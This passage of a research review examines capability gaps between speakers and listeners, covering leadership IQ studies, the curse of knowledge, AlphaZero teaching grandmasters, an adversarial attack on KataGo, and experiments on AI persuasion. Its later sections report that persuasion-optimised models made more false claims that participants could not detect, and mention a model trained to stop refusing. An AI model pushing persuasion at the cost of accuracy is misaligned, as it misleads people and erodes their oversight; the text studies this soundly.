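But intellectual brilliance is much broader than the intelligence a Wonderlic test measures. Estimates of the presidents' IQs correlated with their performance at only 0.31 to 0.34. John Quincy Adams had the highest estimate, between 165 and 175, but experts usually rate him only slightly above average as a president. Thomas Jefferson's estimate was lower, between 145 and 160, yet he was the most intellectually brilliant president on Simonton's measure and usually ranks among the top four.

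Reputation may also explain some of the correlation. Removing the names kept the people marking the adjectives from being swayed by a president's fame, but the biographers knew whom they were describing. A biographer who already considers Jefferson a great president may be more likely to call him insightful.

Simonton's earlier research on 342 European monarchs found a correlation of 0.67 between intelligence and leadership, but it has a similar weakness, because the raters knew who the monarchs were. The result is still interesting because most monarchs inherit their position and don't have to win it by persuading followers. If brilliance puts followers off, it should hurt monarchs less than it hurts candidates.

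Elected leaders have to win over a crowd, which may be why the brightest presidents won so narrowly. In 1969 the psychologist Cecil Gibb concluded cynically from evidence of this kind that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". The presidents' election results fit that remark, but there have been only about 40 presidents, and the economy or a split in the opposing party can decide an election. The comparison also leaves out candidates who lost. According to Antonakis and colleagues, the sample was too small to test for a peak in performance.

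### The gap between leader and follower

All these studies measured the leader but not the gap between leader and follower, which remains a guess. According to a University of Lausanne press release on the study of managers, the best IQ for a leader "depended directly on the average intelligence of their team". Simonton's theory predicts this, but the study did not test the teams, so it could not have shown it.

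Random assignment of the kind Weidmann and colleagues used could settle the question. Researchers would test the ability of leaders and team members, then assign each leader some teams close to the leader's own level and others far below it. They could ask members to explain the leader's plan in their own words and to rate the leader, and they could measure how well each team did. If comprehension is the problem, the explanations should get worse as the gap widens, and the ratings should fall with them. Neither such an experiment nor a replication of the study of managers seems to have appeared by late 2026.

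Until one does, the evidence supports at most a modest penalty in colleagues' ratings of very intelligent middle managers. At an IQ of about 130, the penalty is probably between 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations. The fitted curve predicts a larger penalty for gaps of two to three standard deviations, but that prediction is based on a handful of managers whose followers never took a test.

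## Experts explaining to novices, and AlphaZero teaching grandmasters

None of the studies of the managers measured whether followers understood them. Research on teaching and advice comes closer, because it often measures what listeners can do after an explanation. Most of it concerns gaps in knowledge. The hardest case involves four of the world's best chess players, who tried to learn from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human.

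### The curse of knowledge

To explain something well, a speaker has to estimate what the listener already knows. People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested whether the bias persists when people can earn money by avoiding it.

In one experiment, 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and predicted each company's earnings per share for 1980. A second group of students later read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They had to guess the first group's average prediction for each company, and earned money for each guess within 10% of it. Their best approach was to ignore the 1980 figure, because the first group had never seen it.

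Their guesses drifted towards it anyway. Camerer and colleagues express the size of the bias as a number, w:

guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × first group's prediction

A w of 0 means there is no bias, and a w of 1 means people guess as though everyone had seen the result. If the first group predicted $3.00 a share on average and the company earned $4.00, someone who guessed that the group had predicted $3.50 would have a w of 0.5. Students who had not seen the 1980 earnings guessed the first group's predictions without any consistent error, so the extra knowledge probably caused the bias.

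One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to its report, an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less the next year. A reader who knows the 1980 result may think this remark gave the answer away, but to the first group it was one detail among many.

Telling students the right answer after each company did not clearly reduce their bias, although the groups with and without this feedback had only 13 and 19 members, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Trading did reduce the bias, but an expert explaining something to one novice gets no such correction. When groups of nine students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, their bias was about half as large. The less biased traders had some idea that they were less biased, and they traded slightly more often than the others.

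Experts may not see their knowledge as a handicap. Camerer later auctioned the same information to participants, and preliminary results suggested that people will choose to acquire it even though it makes their guesses worse.

The bias can also affect oversight, because knowing more can lead an overseer to misjudge someone's work. A doctor who already knows the diagnosis when reviewing a colleague's case tends to overestimate how easy it was to reach. Camerer and colleagues expect supervisors who know how a decision turned out to punish sound decisions that had bad results and reward poor ones that happened to work.

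### Why learning makes novices harder to predict

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, found evidence that the curse of knowledge has a cause other than failing to set one's own knowledge aside. In the study, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions. After each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. They went through the whole set three times. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the questions to measure how hard each one was, getting 44% right on average.

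| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the students answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Their average estimate for other students | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Average overestimate, in percentage points | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Correlation between estimates and real difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The overestimate grew only slightly after the first round. Most of it was there from the start, perhaps because even then the students saw each answer before making their estimate. They also became a little worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, which matters more to a teacher deciding what to spend time on.

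Tullis and Feder think the students lost a useful clue to how hard each question was. Someone who struggles to name a capital city can tell from the struggle that the question is hard. By the third round, the students knew almost every answer and needed about four seconds per question, compared with nearly eleven at first, so they could no longer tell hard questions from easy ones by their own experience. They relied on that experience less as they learned, but they had nothing better to use instead. When Tullis and Feder reduced this reliance further in a later experiment, the estimates did not improve.

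This would explain why warnings help so little. Tullis and Feder review earlier research in which people remained biased after being told about the curse of knowledge or asked to take the other person's point of view. Experts who are warned learn that their estimate is probably too high, but not which parts of the subject their listener will find hard.

Trivia is a limited test because the students' expertise consisted of 40 separate facts learned in a single session. Real teachers also get feedback from their pupils' faces and homework. Even so, Tullis and Feder cite studies across many ages and subjects in which teachers overestimated what their pupils knew.

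### Novices taught by experts and by beginners

Pamela Hinds studied the same problem with a practical skill in *The Curse of Expertise* (1999). According to OpenSesame, which sells training courses, participants predicted how long a first-time mobile phone user would need to learn tasks such as saving a voicemail message. The more expert they were, the more they underestimated the time. Asking experts to recall their own first attempts did not help, nor did giving them a list of common beginner problems.

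The experts divided the task into as many steps as beginners did, so they had not forgotten what it involved, but they misjudged how hard each step would be to learn. Hinds suggested that people with intermediate skill might make the best predictions, because they know the task and still remember finding it difficult.

A poor prediction does not always lead to a poor explanation. *Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001) tested explanations directly by having experts and beginners teach novices to wire an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. For example, an expert might say that current needs a closed loop, while a beginner might say which post to connect the red wire to.

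Novices taught by beginners wired the circuit better and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But novices taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field. Hinds and colleagues think that the experts' abstract ideas, which got in the way on the first task, helped the novices transfer what they had learned to the second.

Whether expertise makes someone a worse teacher depends on what the pupil needs to do afterwards. A beginner seems to be the better choice for teaching a novice a single procedure. Overseers need teaching that prepares them more for unfamiliar cases, because they have to recognise faults that nobody described to them in advance. An inspector who has memorised one correct wiring diagram can spot a departure from it but may not recognise faults when the design changes.

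The result also fits badly with the fixed comprehension range in Simonton's models, where listeners either follow a speaker or don't. These novices had more trouble with the experts' instructions but learned more from them that they could apply elsewhere. But the finding comes from one kind of task, and the expert and beginner teachers probably differed in more than how abstractly they spoke. It would be more convincing if the same person had given both kinds of instruction.

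### Showing the expert what the listener knows

If experts explain badly because they lack information about their listeners, giving them that information should help. Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl tested this in *Information About a Layperson's Knowledge Supports Experts in Giving Effective and Efficient Online Advice to Laypersons* (2005). They paired 80 computer experts with 80 laypeople, had each pair communicate in writing as they would through a helpdesk, and varied what the experts could see about the layperson's knowledge of computers.

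Information about the individual made the experts' advice more effective and the exchange more efficient. The experts adjusted their explanations to that person instead of simply writing more plainly for everyone. They could not have done this from a general warning about beginners.

By contrast, the list of common problems in Hinds's study didn't help the experts. The comparison is loose, because those experts were predicting times and these were giving advice. But both results make sense if experts already know that novices struggle in general and need to find out what a particular novice doesn't know. For example, a doctor might carefully explain blood pressure and then cite three clinical trials to a patient who already understands blood pressure but doesn't know what a clinical trial is.

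Part of the barrier between experts and novices is therefore information the speaker lacks but can often get by asking. Asking helps less when the gap is in general ability, because the idea itself may be too hard for the listener.

Helpdesk advice is also easy to check, since the user soon finds out whether the computer works. When advice takes years to prove right or wrong, a listener who understands the explanation might still have trouble judging whether to believe it.

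### The easiness effect

Clear explanations can make that judgement worse. In *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012), the psychologists Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues gave laypeople scientific information in versions that were easier or harder to understand. Readers of the easier versions found the claims more convincing, were more confident in their own judgement of them and felt less need to consult an expert. This is known as the easiness effect.

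The researchers had written those texts for their experiment, so a later one used real articles. *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) compared popular science articles with articles written for experts. Laypeople agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their judgments.

Readers seem to mistake an easy text for an easy subject. A popular article about a drug may leave out the conflicting trials, the patients who dropped out and the argument about what to measure. Readers who follow every sentence reasonably feel that they have understood the subject, but they have understood only the article and lack the information they would need to disagree with it.

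Sloman and Rabb found in 2016 that people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher if they had heard that experts fully understood it, even though they were given no explanation.

A clearer explanation can therefore increase influence and weaken scrutiny at once. Suppose 80 of 100 scientific claims are true. Readers of the technical versions accept half of the true claims and half of the false ones, so they believe 40 true claims and 10 false ones. Readers of the popular versions accept three quarters of each, so they believe 60 true claims and 15 false ones. The second group has learned more but is no better at telling true claims from false ones. If these readers also ask experts for advice less often, they will discover fewer of their 15 mistakes.

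Higher agreement and confidence can be reasonable, since someone who understands an argument better has some reason to be surer of it, and popular articles may well be right most of the time. Clarity can also expose mistakes. A good explanation turns some of what Goldman calls esoteric statements into ones that a novice can check, and a contradiction is easier to see in plain English than in jargon.

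Measures of agreement and confidence can't show which of these effects is larger. A better test would plant errors in clear and technical versions of the same text and count how many errors readers catch. The result probably depends on the writer's goal. Researchers have trained some models to set out each step so that others can check it, and writing this way may help readers find errors they would miss in a smooth summary.

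### Finding teachable ideas inside AlphaZero

The experts in the studies so far were people. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Anyone can copy its moves, but the reasons for them are hard to find in the activity of its large neural network.

Some of that activity resembles human thinking about chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what AlphaZero developed during training. The resemblance may be weaker in the parts of a network that matter most for strong play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different model that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers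 could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper layers.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They first checked whether such ideas were likely to exist. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions in which its internal activity varied, as a rough measure of the number of concepts involved. In one late layer they counted 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. The positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those from the human games. This suggests that such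 ideas exist, but a network trained on its own style of play might represent that style in finer detail even if the detail contains no new ideas.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations and picking the one it rates highest. To find individual concepts, Schut and colleagues compared the chosen continuation with an inferior one. Each position along a continuation produces thousands of numbers inside the network, and the researchers looked for a set of weights that gave the chosen continuation a higher weighted total of these numbers at every step. Among the sets that worked, they took the one whose weights had the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs, which tends to make most of the weights zero.

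Suppose the chosen continuation produced just the numbers 4, 1 and 2, and the rejected one produced 1, 1 and 2. Only the first number differs, so the method would give it a positive weight and the others a weight of zero. If the same weights separate good continuations from bad ones in other positions, those positions may share an idea and can then be used as puzzles to teach it. For ideas that involve preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the method instead looks for weights that give the rejected continuation the higher total.

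To focus on advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart in Elo rating, a measure of playing strength used to predict results. With that gap, the stronger version should win about 61% of the points in a match between them.

This process produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. To test whether each concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They picked the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

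The student learned much faster from puzzles that shared a concept. Fifty passes through a small set of them brought it to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But this stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in human games and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always reconstructed it better, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 both.

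The grandmasters therefore saw a small, carefully chosen part of what the method found, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Many of the rejected candidates were probably useless or already familiar, so the figures don't mean that 98% of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond human understanding. The first filter also tested whether another copy of AlphaZero could learn an idea, and a person might not be able to learn the same ideas.

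### What the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one named the concepts or explained them in words.

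One puzzle shows how subtle the ideas could be. The grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was that Black's pawn had moved one square, but this left Black's king less protected. White could then give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, usually a bad trade, and have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost with the pawn on its original square.

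| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The changes in the table come from the raw scores. The fourth player's published change is 6 percentage points, but moving from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15 is a gain of 9.

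All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. They described the ideas as "clever" and "very interesting", but also "not natural" and hard to spot. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of individual pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

The statistical evidence that the players learned is weaker than it looks in the paper, which gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (how far the average might be off by chance) of 0.12. That would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But the players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The gain is then less than three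 standard errors above zero, which is much weaker but still some evidence of learning.

Chance could have affected the results in other ways. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, with only about four per concept in each phase, so one set could easily have been harder than the other. The player who gained the most had solved no puzzles in the first phase, so his score could not have fallen.

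A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. After studying a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster might expect the next one to be strange too and stop choosing the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players at this level would be less prone to it because they look for unusual ideas all the time. They had controlled for something similar with the AI student by also training it on random AlphaZero positions. The same control would have worked for people, with a second group of grandmasters studying random AlphaZero solutions before taking the same final test.

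Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It is strong evidence that some of the best human players can learn something from a superhuman program just by studying examples. It doesn't show how average club players would do, and the researchers chose grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn these ideas. The players also had limited time and couldn't check how AlphaZero would respond to the moves they suggested, so they might have learned more with better teaching.

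The study also didn't test oversight. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so a higher score means that the players agreed with the program more often. To test whether they could also judge its solutions, the researchers would have needed to include some flawed ones and see whether the players objected.

### What Go players have learned from machines

Much larger samples exist for the board game Go, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. The professionals also played moves that nobody had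 tried before more often, and these new moves tended to be better than new moves had been in the past.

This supports the idea that experts can learn from machines far stronger than themselves, with evidence from a whole profession instead of four volunteers. It is less clear what they learned. Some of the improvement could come from memorising the openings a program plays most often, which requires no understanding of why they work. And because a program graded the play, players who imitated similar programs would score well even where those programs all made the same mistake.

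*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) documents such blind spots in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. A program trained to find KataGo's weaknesses won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It did not play Go well in any ordinary sense, but won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts studied the program's method and learned to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help, although they were still much weaker than KataGo at ordinary Go.

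## AI systems persuading people

AlphaZero could not put its ideas into words, so grandmasters had to work them out from examples, but language models can argue in plain English. Researchers have run large experiments to measure how much these arguments change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with world championship debaters and professional fundraisers. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the researchers published their plans for each experiment before collecting data.

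### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a partner and then rated it again. The partner was either a human persuader or an AI system instructed to persuade. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person.

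A persuader's effect is the difference between the final ratings of people who talked to that persuader and those of the control group, after adjusting for each person's starting rating. Suppose two groups start at an average of 50. If the group that talked to the persuader ends at 64 and the control group ends at 52, the effect is 12 percentage points (pp), because ratings would have risen by two points without the persuader.

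The human persuaders ranged widely in skill. The 132 random laypeople had no special experience, while another 87 had qualified through a four-round online persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

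| Human persuaders | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, moved ratings by about 14 points in the first two experiments. Their lead over the elite debaters rises to 6.0 points if the comparison uses only AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment. No individual human persuader did better than the AI. Skill made a difference among people, but the elite debaters' 3.6-point lead over the random laypeople was smaller than the AI's lead over the debaters.

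The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

### Holding the AI to human speed

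The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while those of their opponents, elite debaters, averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems in the second experiment write and reply at roughly the debaters' pace.

Instructions alone did not achieve this, because some models kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset each model's word target every day:

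target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the intended average length of 51 words, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. If a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, its new target was 41 words, which would bring its final average to 51.

In the same experiment, elite debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at key moments.

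| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |
| AI at human speed | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 |
| Uncoached debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 points in a direct comparison. Coaching contributed to the tie, but most of the AI's advantage came from throughput, the amount of text it could produce in a given time. The unrestricted AI led uncoached debaters by 6.0 points and the restriction lowered its result by 4.2, so throughput accounts for roughly 70% of that lead, although this compares results from two experiments.

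The restriction changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The chat software also slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. With prepared text, they might have narrowed the gap.

Extra words seem to persuade because they carry extra claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any difference between AI and human persuaders.

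Participants' ratings of their partners are consistent with this. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them by only six or seven. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

None of this explains why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves.

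A rough calculation suggests that reading time limits this advantage. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, added 4.2 points, or 2.6 points per doubling. The typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. At 240 words a minute, six replies of 294 words take more than seven minutes to read. Doubling their length would fill the whole conversation with reading, so an AI that wrote even faster would gain little unless the reader agreed to stay longer.

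### Listeners who know less

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). If the AI's arguments were hard to follow, the lead should have been smaller among people who knew less, because they should have had the most trouble following them.

This is only limited evidence against a comprehension barrier. The comparison was between people who knew more and less about an issue, whereas Simonton's models concern general ability. People who know little about an issue also have fewer objections ready and find more of the AI's claims new. And because the issues were ordinary political ones, on which even a very capable speaker can make a good case with familiar ideas, the AI systems didn't need to say anything hard to follow.

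Listeners may also need very little understanding to change their minds. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this for AI systems that act as legal decision-makers. A model that is given only one side's arguments can be swayed without being able to evaluate them, but a model given both sides has to work out which is stronger. If it can't, the two should seem equally convincing. The same reasoning would apply to people, who hear only one side in a conversation with a single persuader.

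Experiments in which models try to persuade other models also suggest that lower capability does not protect against persuasion. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), weaker models were easier to persuade, while the persuader's ability made less difference. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used the same small listener model, with 8 billion parameters, throughout and found that larger models persuaded it more effectively. Models may not respond to arguments as people do, so these results are only suggestive.

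### Larger models and single messages

Comparing AI with people doesn't show whether AI becomes more persuasive as it becomes more capable. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing models of different sizes, because larger models tend to do better at most tasks and size is easier to measure than ability.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 24 models to write messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the researchers assumed that the two largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had at least 300 billion. They gave the other 22 models the same training in following instructions, so that differences in that training would not be mistaken for effects of size. In 2024 they recruited 25,982 American adults and compared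 the opinions of those who had read a message with the opinions of those who had not.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points, so each further point required a much larger increase in size than the last. A model with 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus, which was at least 40 times larger. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by people.

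The larger models' advantage may have come from basic competence. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for readable English, one for staying on the topic and one for arguing the correct side. Models that averaged two points or fewer did not persuade anyone. After adjusting for this score, the researchers found no clear effect of model size. The largest models already had perfect scores, so they cannot gain more from this kind of competence. Reading difficulty and emotional or moral language did not predict how persuasive a model was.

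They also tested for a bend in the curve by adding squared and cubed terms, much as Antonakis and colleagues did with the managers' test scores. Neither term was significant, so they found no sign that persuasion peaks and then falls as models grow. The best-fitting curve levels off, and it predicts that a model 100 times larger than the biggest in the study would be only 1.25 points more persuasive.

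### Size compared with training and prompting

A 200-word message may be too short to show how persuasive a capable model can be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations instead, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

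The study compared the effect of scale with the effects of post-training and prompting. In post-training, developers shape how a model responds after it has learned from a huge body of text. Prompting means giving the model instructions before a conversation.

One post-training method used a second model to choose replies. The second model was GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

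| Change | Effect on persuasion (pp) | Effect on share of accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | +1.6 | no consistent pattern |
| 100 times the training computation | +3.2 | no consistent pattern |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the most promising reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (newer GPT-4o) |
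| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Information about the listener | +0.4 | not given |

Scale here means the computation used in training, and its estimated effect comes from a line fitted through all the models. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed in persuasiveness by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Choosing the most promising reply raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

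The effect of scale was clearest among open models that the researchers trained in the same way, where ten times the computation added 1.8 points. Among models that companies post-trained by their own methods, the estimated gain was 0.3 points, with a margin of error from -1.2 to +1.9. The experiment therefore supports an effect of scale only for the open models, although *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes persuasion as rising with scale in both groups.

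The best training method may depend on the setting. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested single texts on 835 Americans, using a small model they had first trained on conspiracy articles to stop it from refusing. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its persuasive effect by 0.3 standard deviations, but further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added almost nothing. In the earlier results on conversations, imitation was the method that didn't help.

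These results show that a developer can make a modestly capable model more persuasive without making it better at anything else, so ranking models by general capability is a poor way to predict their influence.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Across all the conversations in the *Levers* study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But changes that made a model more persuasive often made it less accurate. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly.

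The number of false claims can rise even faster than their share. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from their results that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them false, or between six and seven false claims. The average system in the study made 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them false, or about one false claim.

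False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. Telling one version of Llama to make up information did not increase its persuasiveness, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The loss of accuracy more likely occurs because a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of good ones. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones made fewer errors, so greater capability does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

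The later contest with human experts produced the more troubling result for oversight. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

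People in these conversations were therefore open to influence but poor at oversight. The task gave them no search engine and no opposing speaker to point out mistakes, so the result doesn't show how well they could check claims with help. But someone who relies on their impression of a conversation has little protection against a fluent speaker who is wrong.

### Results from newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two rounds, in August and November 2025. It measured the change in the share of people who took the side the model argued for. In the first round, AI conversations raised this share by 20.3 percentage points on tuition fees for illegal immigrants, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, AI conversations raised it by 13.6 points,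 compared with an estimated 5.9 points for an advertisement tested in an earlier study.

That earlier study used Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

Their two rounds don't test this directly because the design changed between them. In the first, the models argued only one side of each issue, and in the second they argued against whatever the participant already believed. Grok 4 took part in both, and its effect on opinions about the minimum wage fell from 12.7 points in the first round to 10.7 in the second, which shows how much the change in design could matter.

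Using Grok 4 as the baseline gives a fairer comparison. The table shows how far each other company's model was ahead of Grok 4 on the minimum wage, calculated as that model's published effect minus Grok 4's.

| Company's models | Lead over Grok 4, August (pp) | Lead over Grok 4, November (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
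| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | −1.0 | 3.8 |

All three companies' newer models did better against Grok 4 than their older models did. The differences are small compared with their margins of error, and Grok may have been worse at the second task. Still, the pattern is consistent with newer models being more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation based on claims. Telling a model to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. People changed their opinions more in conversations where the model urged them to do something, such as call a representative. The models may have done this more with people who already seemed receptive, so the link may not be causal.

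Some even newer models have so far been tested only with automated methods. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine such tests on 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tests used another model as the listener or the judge. The persuasiveness rankings from the nine tests agreed only weakly, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another.

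Much of this disagreement came from differences in what the tests asked models to do. More capable models scored higher in most tests of honest argument but not in most tests of manipulation, partly because they often refused to manipulate and a refusal counted as zero. A low score on a manipulation test could therefore mean either that a model was unable to manipulate the listener or that it declined to try.

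None of these studies found that models become less persuasive as they become more capable. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o despite being larger, but differences in post-training can explain this. The evidence supports the claim that persuasiveness rises with capability, but the rise is uneven and often smaller than the effect of training a model to persuade.

### Changing opinions and prompting action

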